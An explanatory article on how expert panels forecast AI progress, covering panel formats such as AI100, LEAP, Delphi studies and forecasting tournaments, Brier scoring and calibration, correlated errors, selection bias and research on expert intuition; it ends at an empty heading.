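# Expert panels that forecast the future of AI: how they work, what their reading of history adds, and how far to trust them

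## What an expert panel is and what it produces

An expert panel is a group of people with relevant knowledge whom an organisation chooses and asks for a joint or combined judgement. In artificial intelligence (AI), panels range from a dozen professors writing a report together to several hundred specialists who fill in a questionnaire every month and may never meet. Governments and companies use the results to plan, and newspapers quote them as what "experts" believe. Some panels describe where the field has been going, some sketch futures worth preparing for, and some estimate the probability that an event will happen by a given date.

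### Why ask experts at all

Expert judgements are collected because something has to substitute for scientific evidence where it is sparse or missing, according to Baret, Révai and colleagues in a chapter on how the OECD (a policy organisation of mostly rich countries) gathers such judgements about AI. Nobody has data on 2040, and even the current state of AI is hard to assess. Test results are scattered across technical papers and quickly go out of date, and projections often rely on unfinished research. Some of the knowledge also stays inside companies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, that the leading AI laboratories are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up their own research but may be reluctant to share what they find.

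The United Nations (2026) scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, points out that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear it may be too late to act on it. That is a good reason to ask experts, though not to assume their answers will be right. Sarma and colleagues note that people who know AI systems well still have no track record at predicting when machines will match humans in general.

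### From a joint report to a standing panel

The types of panel fall on a rough scale, according to how much of the procedure the organisers fix in advance.

In the least structured kind of panel, a small group writes a joint report. One example is AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. It grew out of a 2008–09 panel whose questions proved too large for a single study, and every five years a standing committee recruits a new group of researchers. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired the 2026 group, which had 12 members (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The members of such a group draw on their knowledge, their reading and their arguments with each other to produce a text that they all put their names to. Readers usually cannot tell from it how sure each member was.

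In a one-off survey, many people answer the same questions separately. The result is a spread of answers, usually summarised by the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. In an early example, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents how likely it was that, once machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, far superior machines would follow within two years. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19%. A minority of high answers raises the mean but hardly moves the median.

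Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, objects that surveys record what people think but not why, and that all the answers could be wrong in the same way. Avin would therefore treat survey results as evidence of current belief, not as calibrated predictions. Newer surveys do collect reasons, at some expense. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), respondents spent eight hours on average, wrote out their reasoning, and heard back from the organisers if their probabilities were inconsistent. Surveys can thus involve anything from choosing an option in a drop-down menu to a day's paid work, but even the more demanding ones don't remove the risk of a shared error.

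In a Delphi study, people give anonymous estimates in two or more rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, so the output is a set of revised estimates. The OECD used a modified version to have computer scientists judge whether AI could answer questions from tests written for humans. Panels can also assess the present rather than forecast, as this one mostly did.

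In scored elicitation, the organisers also test each expert, typically on questions whose answers they can check, and give more weight to those who did well. This produces a single weighted estimate, usually with a range around it. Baret and colleagues mention that valid weights are hard to obtain and that experts may take offence.

In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to many events with deadlines, and the organisers score the forecasts as the deadlines pass. This produces both a set of forecasts and a ranking of the forecasters. The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of that tournament. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines "superforecaster level" as the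 level of the best human forecasters, or of a group of them combined, rather than perfect foresight. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 applied the format to long-term dangers, including AI.

The last type is the standing panel, which answers repeated surveys and so produces a series of forecasts over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the main one for AI, known as LEAP. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed LEAP's 339 experts, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. If two surveys a few years apart reach different people, a shift in the median may mean that experts changed their minds or only that different experts replied. Researchers can largely tell which happened if they put the same questions to a standing panel. LEAP first repeated a question from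 its opening survey in the round described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### Trends, scenarios and forecasts

More structure does not by itself settle what sort of statement comes out at the end, and readers often take one sort for another.

A trend description covers the past and present, and sometimes says a little about the future. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the 12 takeaways of the latest AI100 report. According to one, the main advances of the past five years came from building AI with ever more data and computing power, and that approach is now running into limits on both. According to the last, if the pace holds, readers should expect the next five years to surprise them "just as much". None of the 12 has a probability attached. Readers can check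 the description of the past five years against the record, but the outlook is harder to check because nobody has said how surprised people must be in 2031, or who will measure it. Wooldridge's group did revisit the predictions of its 2021 predecessor, and the talk announced as Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) was to close with the question of why insiders had underestimated how far growth in data and computing power would carry the field. Such a review is useful, but its verdict is in words, which makes it hard to compare with another panel's.

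A scenario is a description of one way things could go, detailed enough to plan with. Karger and colleagues wrote three for the year 2030. In the "slow" one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" one, it handles almost all the jobs that would take five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. Sarma and colleagues justify scenarios by comparing them to defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. By that standard, a scenario is good if preparing for it was worthwhile, even if it never happens, because it was not a prediction.

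Once people attach probabilities to the scenarios, they are forecasting. The economists in the same survey gave, on average, a 38.6% probability to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. They also gave conditional forecasts, which apply only if a given scenario occurs. Their median forecast for annual US economic growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. If progress by 2030 turns out to be slow or moderate, nobody will be able to check whether the 3.5% forecast was right.

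Specialists also mix these things up. In the first LEAP report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a similar "rapid" scenario. The question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" was the best match. These are different quantities, since someone certain that 23% of panelists would pick "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would answer 23% while giving no chance to "rapid" being the majority's choice. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers objected.

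### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a stated probability, a deadline, and a rule fixed in advance for deciding what happened. Applying that rule is called resolution. One LEAP question concerns the share of US work hours in 2030 that generative AI will assist. Manifold's prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces the rule, which uses a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar study selected by an appointed panel. Even with this careful rule, the answer will depend partly on how the chosen study counts assisted hours. LEAP's respondents saw a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a paper, but a later version gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

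For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

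Squaring the errors rewards honesty, because forecasters can expect the lowest score when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose that events of some type happen 80% of the time. A forecaster who says 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and saying 60% also gives 0.20.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives events an 80% chance, about eight in ten of them happen. But good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 50 of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A second forecaster says 90% to half of the questions, of which 45 in 50 turn out "yes", and 10% to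 the rest, of which 5 in 50 do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Many questions about AI ask for a quantity or a date, and forecasters answer these with quantiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, and their 50th percentile is their median. On the work-hours question, the middle answer among LEAP's experts was 9% for the 25th percentile and 18% for the 50th, so the typical expert saw a 75% chance that AI would assist at least 9% of hours. If forecasters are well calibrated, about a quarter of outcomes should fall below their 25th percentiles.

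Charts of survey results often show a different kind of percentile, which compares forecasts across people. For example, Murphy and colleagues report that the top quarter of experts expect most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from AI-discovered ones, while the bottom quarter expect less than 10%. This range shows how much the experts disagree, but any one of them may be very sure of their forecast or hardly sure at all.

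All of this requires many resolved questions. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since an 80% forecast is compatible with either result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, will arrive only once, if it arrives at all. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. In practice, researchers can score a panel on nearer events but must guess how far that skill extends.

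### Capability, deployment and effects on society

A precise forecast can still mislead a reader who has another event in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three targets. A capability arrives when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have worked that capability into widely used products or routines. Societal effects begin when AI measurably changes productivity, employment or security on a large scale. A question about AI's score on very hard mathematics problems concerns capability, the question about work hours concerns deployment, and a question about the share of adults in the labour force concerns societal effects.

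Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is dating the first capable system and the economist is dating its effect on the job market. Together, the two dates imply a lag of at least 15 years. There is precedent for such a long lag, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software can spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and very capable AI might help with its own introduction, so the length of the lag is also open to dispute.

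Forecasters can disagree even when they are answering the same question. Karger and colleagues held capability fixed by asking everyone about growth in the rapid scenario, and told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. (This separation is imperfect, because an ability counted only if AI exercised it as cheaply and reliably as a human, and cost partly determines adoption.) For the late 2040s, the economists' median forecast was 3.5% growth a year and the AI specialists' was 5.3%. Forecasts differed even more within each group. Most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from differing beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from differing beliefs about how fast AI would improve. A panel made up only of people who build AI would be working largely outside its field on questions about AI's effects.

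## Choosing the members: how many, and from which fields

An organiser can invite people from other fields if the worry is that the panel will stray outside its own, or simply invite more people if the worry is individual mistakes. Both take time and money, and how much either improves the forecast depends mostly on whether the members tend to make the same mistakes.

### What an average gains from disagreement

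Suppose each member names the year in which AI will reach some milestone, and the organiser takes the mean of the answers. Once the milestone arrives, this equation always holds:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' answers from their mean. Measured by squared error, the mean is never less accurate than the members are on average, and it is more accurate whenever they disagree.

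Suppose the milestone arrives in 2040, and a panel of three predicted 2030, 2035 and 2055. They were off by 10, 5 and 15 years, so their average squared error is (100 + 25 + 225)/3, or about 117. The variance of their answers is also about 117, and their mean is exactly right. A second panel predicted 2045, 2050 and 2055. Its members were off by 5, 10 and 15 years, so individually they were just as accurate, but they all predicted too late a date, so their errors didn't cancel out. The variance of their answers is only about 17, and their mean, 2050, is ten years late.

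Adding diversity can raise or lower a panel's error, because a new member changes both terms on the right of the equation. If someone who says 2090 joins the second panel, the variance rises from 17 to 313, but the average squared error rises from 117 to 713, and the mean moves to 2060, twice as far off as before. If the newcomer says 2020 instead, the mean moves to 2042.5. That person is 20 years out, the worst forecaster of the four, but reduces the mean's error from 10 years to 2.5. The mean can also be less accurate than the best member, as in the original second panel, where the member who said 2045 was closer. The equation applies only to means, while AI surveys mostly report medians.

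Nobody knows in advance which way the errors will run, but we can calculate how much less accurate a second group can be before adding it makes the panel worse. Suppose a panel gives equal weight to the average answer from a group of AI researchers and the average answer from a group of economists. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the combined answer should beat the AI researchers' own as long as the economists' typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated, 1 means they always move together), the limit falls to about 1.3 times. At 0.8 it is about 1.1. A mixed panel therefore beats a uniform one when the outsiders are nearly as accurate as the insiders and go wrong for different reasons.

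### Why three hundred experts can be worth two

The same reasoning applies to individuals. Suppose a panel has n equally good experts whose errors each have a standard deviation of s, with a correlation of r between any two of them. The variance of the error in their average is

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula comes from writing the variance of the average as a sum over all n² pairings of experts, divided by n². The n pairings of an expert with themselves contribute s² each, and the other n(n − 1) contribute rs² each. As the panel grows, the second term in the brackets, which comes from the experts' separate mistakes, shrinks, while the first term, r, stays the same.

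With s = 10 years, the standard error of the average (the square root of that variance) comes out as follows.

| Size of panel | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 3.2 years | 5.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 300 experts | 0.6 years | 4.5 years | 7.1 years |

If the correlation between experts' errors (r) is 0.5, expanding a panel from 10 to 300 experts makes its average forecast about four months more accurate. Keeping the panel at ten but choosing experts whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 makes it more than two years more accurate. At r = 0.5, the average of 300 experts is about as accurate as the average of two experts whose errors are independent. Unless r is close to zero, shared training and sources limit a panel's accuracy more than small size does.

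Nobody can estimate r from the answers alone. An error that everyone shares moves all the answers together without changing their spread, so close agreement may mean that the experts are right or that they all read the same papers. The margins of error that surveys publish don't account for shared errors either. For example, Murphy and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 22.1% to 23.7% around the experts' average answer of 23% on "rapid" progress. That interval accounts for chance in which experts happened to answer, but not for a mistake they have in common.

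Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the usual argument for the "wisdom of the crowd" assumes independent and unbiased judgements. Organisers can easily undermine that independence, as Murphy and colleagues did when they showed every respondent to their survey's work-hours question the same outdated starting value. Anyone who reasoned "five times today's level" therefore began from about half the midpoint of the revised range. There is also some evidence of shared error in AI forecasts, since both the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT underestimated progress up to 2025.

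### The OECD's attempt at a bigger panel

In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills* project, computer scientists rated AI on human tests. The project relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts. Baret and colleagues describe how the organisers tested whether they could recruit many more, and whether a larger group would give different or steadier ratings.

The organisers drew up a list of about 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries. The core group had recommended 119 of them, and the team found the other 51 through laboratory websites, conference lists and similar sources. The first short email asked only whether the person was interested, on the theory that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. Forty-four replied. The organisers randomly assigned them to four groups of 11. One group would receive €800, another would become co-authors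 of a future report, a third would get both, and the last would get nothing. Separately, 19 graduate students signed up for €250 each.

Of the 170 scientists, 18 finished the survey (about one in nine), as did 15 of the 19 students. Offering both money and co-authorship worked best. More than half of those offered only money finished, against fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. With 11 people in a group, fewer than one in five means at most two people, so the exact rates mean little, but the gap is large. Those who finished mostly said afterwards that they had taken part out of interest in the test itself. Personal recommendations seemed to help too, as 29% of the recommended scientists answered the first email, against 20% of the rest, but the organisers found no statistically significant difference in response between the two groups.

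In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, 12 core experts and 33 newcomers rated how likely AI was to solve science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. Average confidence was 78% in the core group and 73% among the newcomers on easy questions, 62% and 53% on medium ones, and 56% and 45% on hard ones. The OECD considered these results similar, concluded that more experts added no value, and went back to small groups.

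That was probably the right decision given the cost, but the comparison is a weak test of whether panel size matters. The newcomers' ratings were lower at every level, by 11 points on the hard questions, and a larger group should make an average steadier without moving it up or down. The gap more likely came from other differences between the groups. Nearly half the newcomers were students, and the newcomers answered alone, whereas the core group had received the questions in advance and discussed them at a meeting. Agreement between the groups also doesn't show that both were right. The OECD could check 16 of the questions against GPT-3.5, a model of the time, which solved 12 of them. The experts' average rating was on the correct side of 50% for 13 of the 16, one more than they would have got right by answering "yes" to everything.

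Small panels can produce fragile majorities, as happened in the project's work on adult numeracy. In 2021, 11 experts rated the questions, and the OECD counted AI as able to solve a question if most of them said so. Five experts were negative about almost every question and four were mostly positive, so a single vote often decided the result. By this measure, AI's performance on the hardest questions had fallen by 35 percentage points since 2016, which the OECD called counter-intuitive. The organisers then brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, who found the task easier and disagreed less but gave much the same overall ratings. A larger panel would have made the majorities less fragile but would not have removed the split, which arose largely because the experts had different ideas of what a single AI system was supposed to handle.

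### Whether the fields disagree

LEAP is better suited to studying the effect of members' backgrounds, because its organisers recruited by field and have several hundred people to compare. They wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited computer scientists who were among the most-cited authors on AI, spread across age groups, or who had written the top-rated papers at leading conferences. Economists came from citation lists, conferences on AI and an existing panel of prominent US economists. The organisers found industry staff among contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies, and policy specialists at think tanks and research institutes. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and added 172 people other invitees had recommended. Experts earn $2,000 a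 year if they complete every survey.

The 339 panel members who completed at least one of the first three surveys consist of 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists are professors. Twenty of the industry staff work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that there are no systematic differences between the fields, such as economists being more sceptical about AI progress than company employees. They compared every pair of groups on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, which made 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them. Chance alone would produce about 20 if the groups were identical, but the excess of 12 is hard to interpret because the same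 people and questions recur across the comparisons. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge that comparisons between groups this small can miss real differences.

Experts in the same field still disagreed widely. A quarter of all the experts expected AI to assist at most 9% of US work hours in 2030, and another quarter expected at least 30%.

This weakens one common argument for mixed panels. If economists and computer scientists give the same average answer, their averages have the same error, and combining them doesn't reduce it. On questions like LEAP's, an organiser who wants errors to cancel may do better to recruit people who reason differently, whatever their field. Superforecasters differed from the experts more than the fields differed from each other, predicting significantly less progress in 26% of comparisons and significantly more in 4%. This may be partly due to the larger groups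 in that comparison, which make differences easier to detect. The median expert thought that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%.

Even that kind of difference can shrink. LEAP twice asked its members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 stands for a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap halved in nine months. Both groups could follow the same news during that time, which may have moved them closer to the truth or misled them both.

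Forecasters from different fields agree on some questions and differ on others. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecasts of US economic growth up to 2030 were between 2.4% and 2.5% a year in every group, including the general public. But the fields differed when asked about the economy of 2050 after rapid AI progress. The economists expected 6% unemployment and thought workers would receive 45% of economic output, while the AI specialists expected 8% and 40%. This is probably because forecasts for 2030 rely on recent data that everyone has seen, while forecasts for 2050 depend more on each person's theories. An organiser can't tell beforehand which questions will divide the fields, so mixed membership is a precaution that will make no difference on many questions.

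Mixing specialisms also broadens what the panel knows. Baret and colleagues note that experts on language systems may not have heard of recent advances in computer vision, so they may rate AI too low on questions with pictures. Often only one or two members know of the system that settles a question, and in an average of 12 answers, each member's answer counts for only a twelfth. The panel benefits fully only if the members who know can tell the others, which is why the OECD added a meeting to its Delphi rounds. A mixed group also needs more help from whoever runs the meeting, since its members don't share a vocabulary.

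### Who ends up on a panel

Selection bias arises when the process that puts people on a panel also favours certain opinions. In AI it can start long before anyone is invited, because people who expect a technology to succeed soon are more likely to make a career of it. Experts' public predictions then come mostly from these optimists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that a group selected this way would put human-level AI about two decades too early. Striking predictions are also more likely to be published than dull ones, and the paper guessed that this makes published statements up to a decade more optimistic than survey answers. Nobody had measured either effect. Experts can also expect progress to be slower than it turns out to be, as the XPT's results show, so it would be unwise to add 20 years to every expert's date.

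People's public forecasts seem to differ from their survey answers. The leaders of the main AI companies had publicly predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, and most of LEAP's panel rejected such early dates. Company leaders have an obvious stake in bold forecasts, which attract investors and staff. Employees often have a stake too, yet the industry members of LEAP didn't stand out from the economists. That is mildly reassuring, but only about the employees who joined. Of the 1,640 industry staff on the organisers' lists, 57 took part (3.5%), compared with 11% of policy specialists.

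Such low response rates are normal. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, offered them $100 an hour, and got 147 completed surveys, or 3%. The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, and only 35% worked in North America, compared with 55% of those invited. When so few people reply, small differences in willingness to reply have a large effect on the results. If 40% of a field expects rapid progress, and 4% of that group answers the survey compared with 2% of their colleagues, then 57% of the answers will come from people who expect rapid progress, even though they are a minority of the field.

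The standard remedy is reweighting. If a type of person is twice as common among respondents as among invitees, each such person's answer counts half as much. LEAP's organisers reweighted for age, experience, continent and several other traits, including ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, many of whose members worry about risks from AI. On a deliberately broad definition, 28% of respondents had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of invitees. The organisers also reweighted for employment at a top AI laboratory, which applied to 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Reweighting hardly changed the main results. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, reweighting the economists noticeably changed some long-range forecasts of labour-force participation, though by much less than the economists' own uncertainty.

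Reweighting can only correct for traits that the organisers have recorded. If, among 50-year-old European economists, those who find AI exciting reply more often than those who find it tedious, the adjusted figures will be as skewed as the raw ones. The problem continues after recruitment because people drop out. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second.

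The best argument for including insiders, despite worries about their bias, is that they know more. The people with the strongest motive to exaggerate a company's progress are often the only ones who have seen it. LEAP's members faced this problem when they forecast whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind had said that the company was close to solving one. Members who gave high probabilities often treated this as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly didn't mention it. One of the latter attributed such optimism to "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Both reactions were reasonable because outsiders could not check the claim.

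Keeping insiders off a panel would therefore remove both a bias and some of the best information. In practice, organisers have more trouble recruiting insiders than keeping them out. Baret and colleagues found that computer scientists in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy, and suspected that €800 was too little pay to attract them.

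## What informal expert judgement gets right and wrong

Informal expert judgement is an estimate based on a person's knowledge and experience, without a fixed procedure, a stated model or later scoring. Most of what a small panel writes in a joint report is informal judgement, and so are many of the numbers people give in surveys. Psychologists have studied for decades how well such judgement works in other professions, from nursing to stockbroking. Their findings help explain how experts can know AI very well and still be poor at predicting when advances will come.

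### What experience adds

Experts often know more than they can explain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. AI researchers probably have similar knowledge. Someone who has watched many attempts to train a model go wrong may recognise trouble early, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts.

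Intuition is also fast. Fire commanders usually think of a single plan, run through it in their heads, and use it if they see nothing wrong. An expert panel can likewise take an afternoon to answer a question that would take months to model formally.

Experience can also reveal obstacles that a graph leaves out. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge forecast AI in 1993 by extending trends in hardware. Ten years later he acknowledged that the hardware might arrive before anyone had solved the software problem, according to *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning work and money, from goals that need a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Announced release dates for video games, for example, are often too early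 but rarely absurd. Their example of a problem that needs a new idea is the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. An expert who can tell a panel which kind of goal it is forecasting gives it a good idea of how wide its range of dates should be.

An expert may notice that a trend is about to break. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an abnormal situation among the signs of real expertise, and they want people to supervise statistical rules because changed conditions can make a rule obsolete. In 2004, the speed of individual processors stopped growing as it had before, and the industry had to turn to running many operations in parallel. Someone extending the old graph would have missed this, but an engineer working on the chips might have seen it coming. However, Kahneman and Klein's examples are doctors and firefighters noticing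 something odd about the patient or building in front of them. Foreseeing a break three years ahead is harder, and those examples don't show that experts can do it.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman became known for documenting errors of judgement, and Klein for studying professionals who judge well. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands, but their skill shows over time.

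Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that an expert's competence depends on the task as well as the person. Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. People in the second group are no less educated, but they mostly have to predict human behaviour, in cases that differ from one another, and they find out late or never whether they were right.

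Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but not on signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher who is very good at predicting whether an experiment will work may have no skill at predicting when AI will do most office jobs.

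Researchers may not be able to tell a correct intuition from a wrong one, since both feel the same. People are confident when their information is consistent, even if it is limited and repetitive. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count reproducible superior performance as part of expertise and warn against relying on how an expert reasons instead. But AI panels recruit largely by citations and standing in the field, which reward good research rather than good forecasts.

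### Next year and twenty years from now

How well AI forecasting meets the two conditions depends on how far ahead the forecast looks.

AI development over the next year is fairly predictable, because much of what companies will release is already in development and scores on a given test often rise in a recognisable pattern. Over twenty years, it also depends on elections, wars, investment booms and ideas that nobody has had yet. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as close to impossible, and long-term AI forecasting involves a good deal of politics.

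Some long trends are dependable, though. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They think the steady growth in computing power passes this test, since it has outlasted several changes of technology and seems to need little more than a functioning market economy. But a forecaster who knows how much computing power will be available in 2046 still has to judge how much human-level AI needs, and whether anything else is missing.

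The contrast is sharper in how much feedback forecasters get. Someone who makes 50 one-year forecasts every January will have 500 results after a decade, while someone who starts making twenty-year forecasts at 30 gets the first result at 50. Even then, it may be impossible to tell whether the forecast was right. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to score old forecasts and found many of them too vague to judge. Few came with a stated level of confidence, and most had no simple forecasting method to compare them with.

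Shorter-range forecasts can be checked, though sometimes only after several years. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). However, people learn from this feedback only if they record their forecasts and go back to them, and few AI researchers have any professional reason to do so.

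One-year forecasts can therefore meet both conditions, at least for people who track their results. This fits the evidence from the IARPA tournament that gave superforecasters their name. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament's questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead. Twenty-year forecasts fail the feedback condition and largely fail the regularity condition. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the helpful features on Shanteau's list clearly applies to predicting when human-level AI will arrive, namely that people expect some errors. They recommend breaking the question into parts and making interim predictions that events can test sooner.

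### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasting comes from politics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began collecting predictions that events could prove wrong, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

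The study followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) puts it at some 28,000. Both figures may be right, because a typical question had three possible outcomes and the experts gave each its own probability. One question might ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts divided ten points among the outcomes. Tetlock then scored their calibration and their ability to tell events that would happen from events that would not.

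Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which would give each of three outcomes a probability of one third. The average expert did only slightly better than the chimpanzee, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Years of experience made no difference, and neither did forecasting within their own specialism. Some knowledge did help, since the experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates. According to Gardner and Tetlock, further knowledge stops helping once someone knows about as much as an attentive reader of a good newspaper.

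Accuracy did vary with style of thinking, which Tetlock described using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms. "Hedgehogs" explain most things by one big idea and often call events certain or impossible. "Foxes" draw on many, sometimes conflicting, ideas and often say "however". Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes beat the simple rule as well. After a surprise, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts within their own field, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Experts who appeared often in the media also tended to do worse than less famous colleagues. This is a concern for AI panels, which often recruit well-known people with a strong view of where their field is going.

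Hedgehogs are less of a problem when the organiser averages the panel's answers. Collins reports that the average of all hedgehog forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes. Hedgehogs believe in different big ideas, so their large errors partly cancel out.

Tetlock's results may be a little unfair to experts. The questions were hard, and the fixed options ruled out absurd random guesses, such as the economy growing a millionfold. Many experts probably also answered off the top of their heads, with nothing at stake. And results about politics may not apply to technology. Still, simple rules have also done well in AI. In 1989, David Levy asked 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. Thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, one correctly said 1997, 28 gave dates from 1998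 to 2056, and one said never. Computer chess had by then improved steadily for two decades, and MIRI's essay points out that people who simply extended the trend were almost exactly right.

The essay also gives an example that favours the experts. In a survey published in 1973, researchers most often said that computers would take more than 50 years to show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Few people would say that computers had reached that level by 2023. But "more than 50 years" covers everything from 51 years to never, so it was a fairly safe answer.

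### Five common errors

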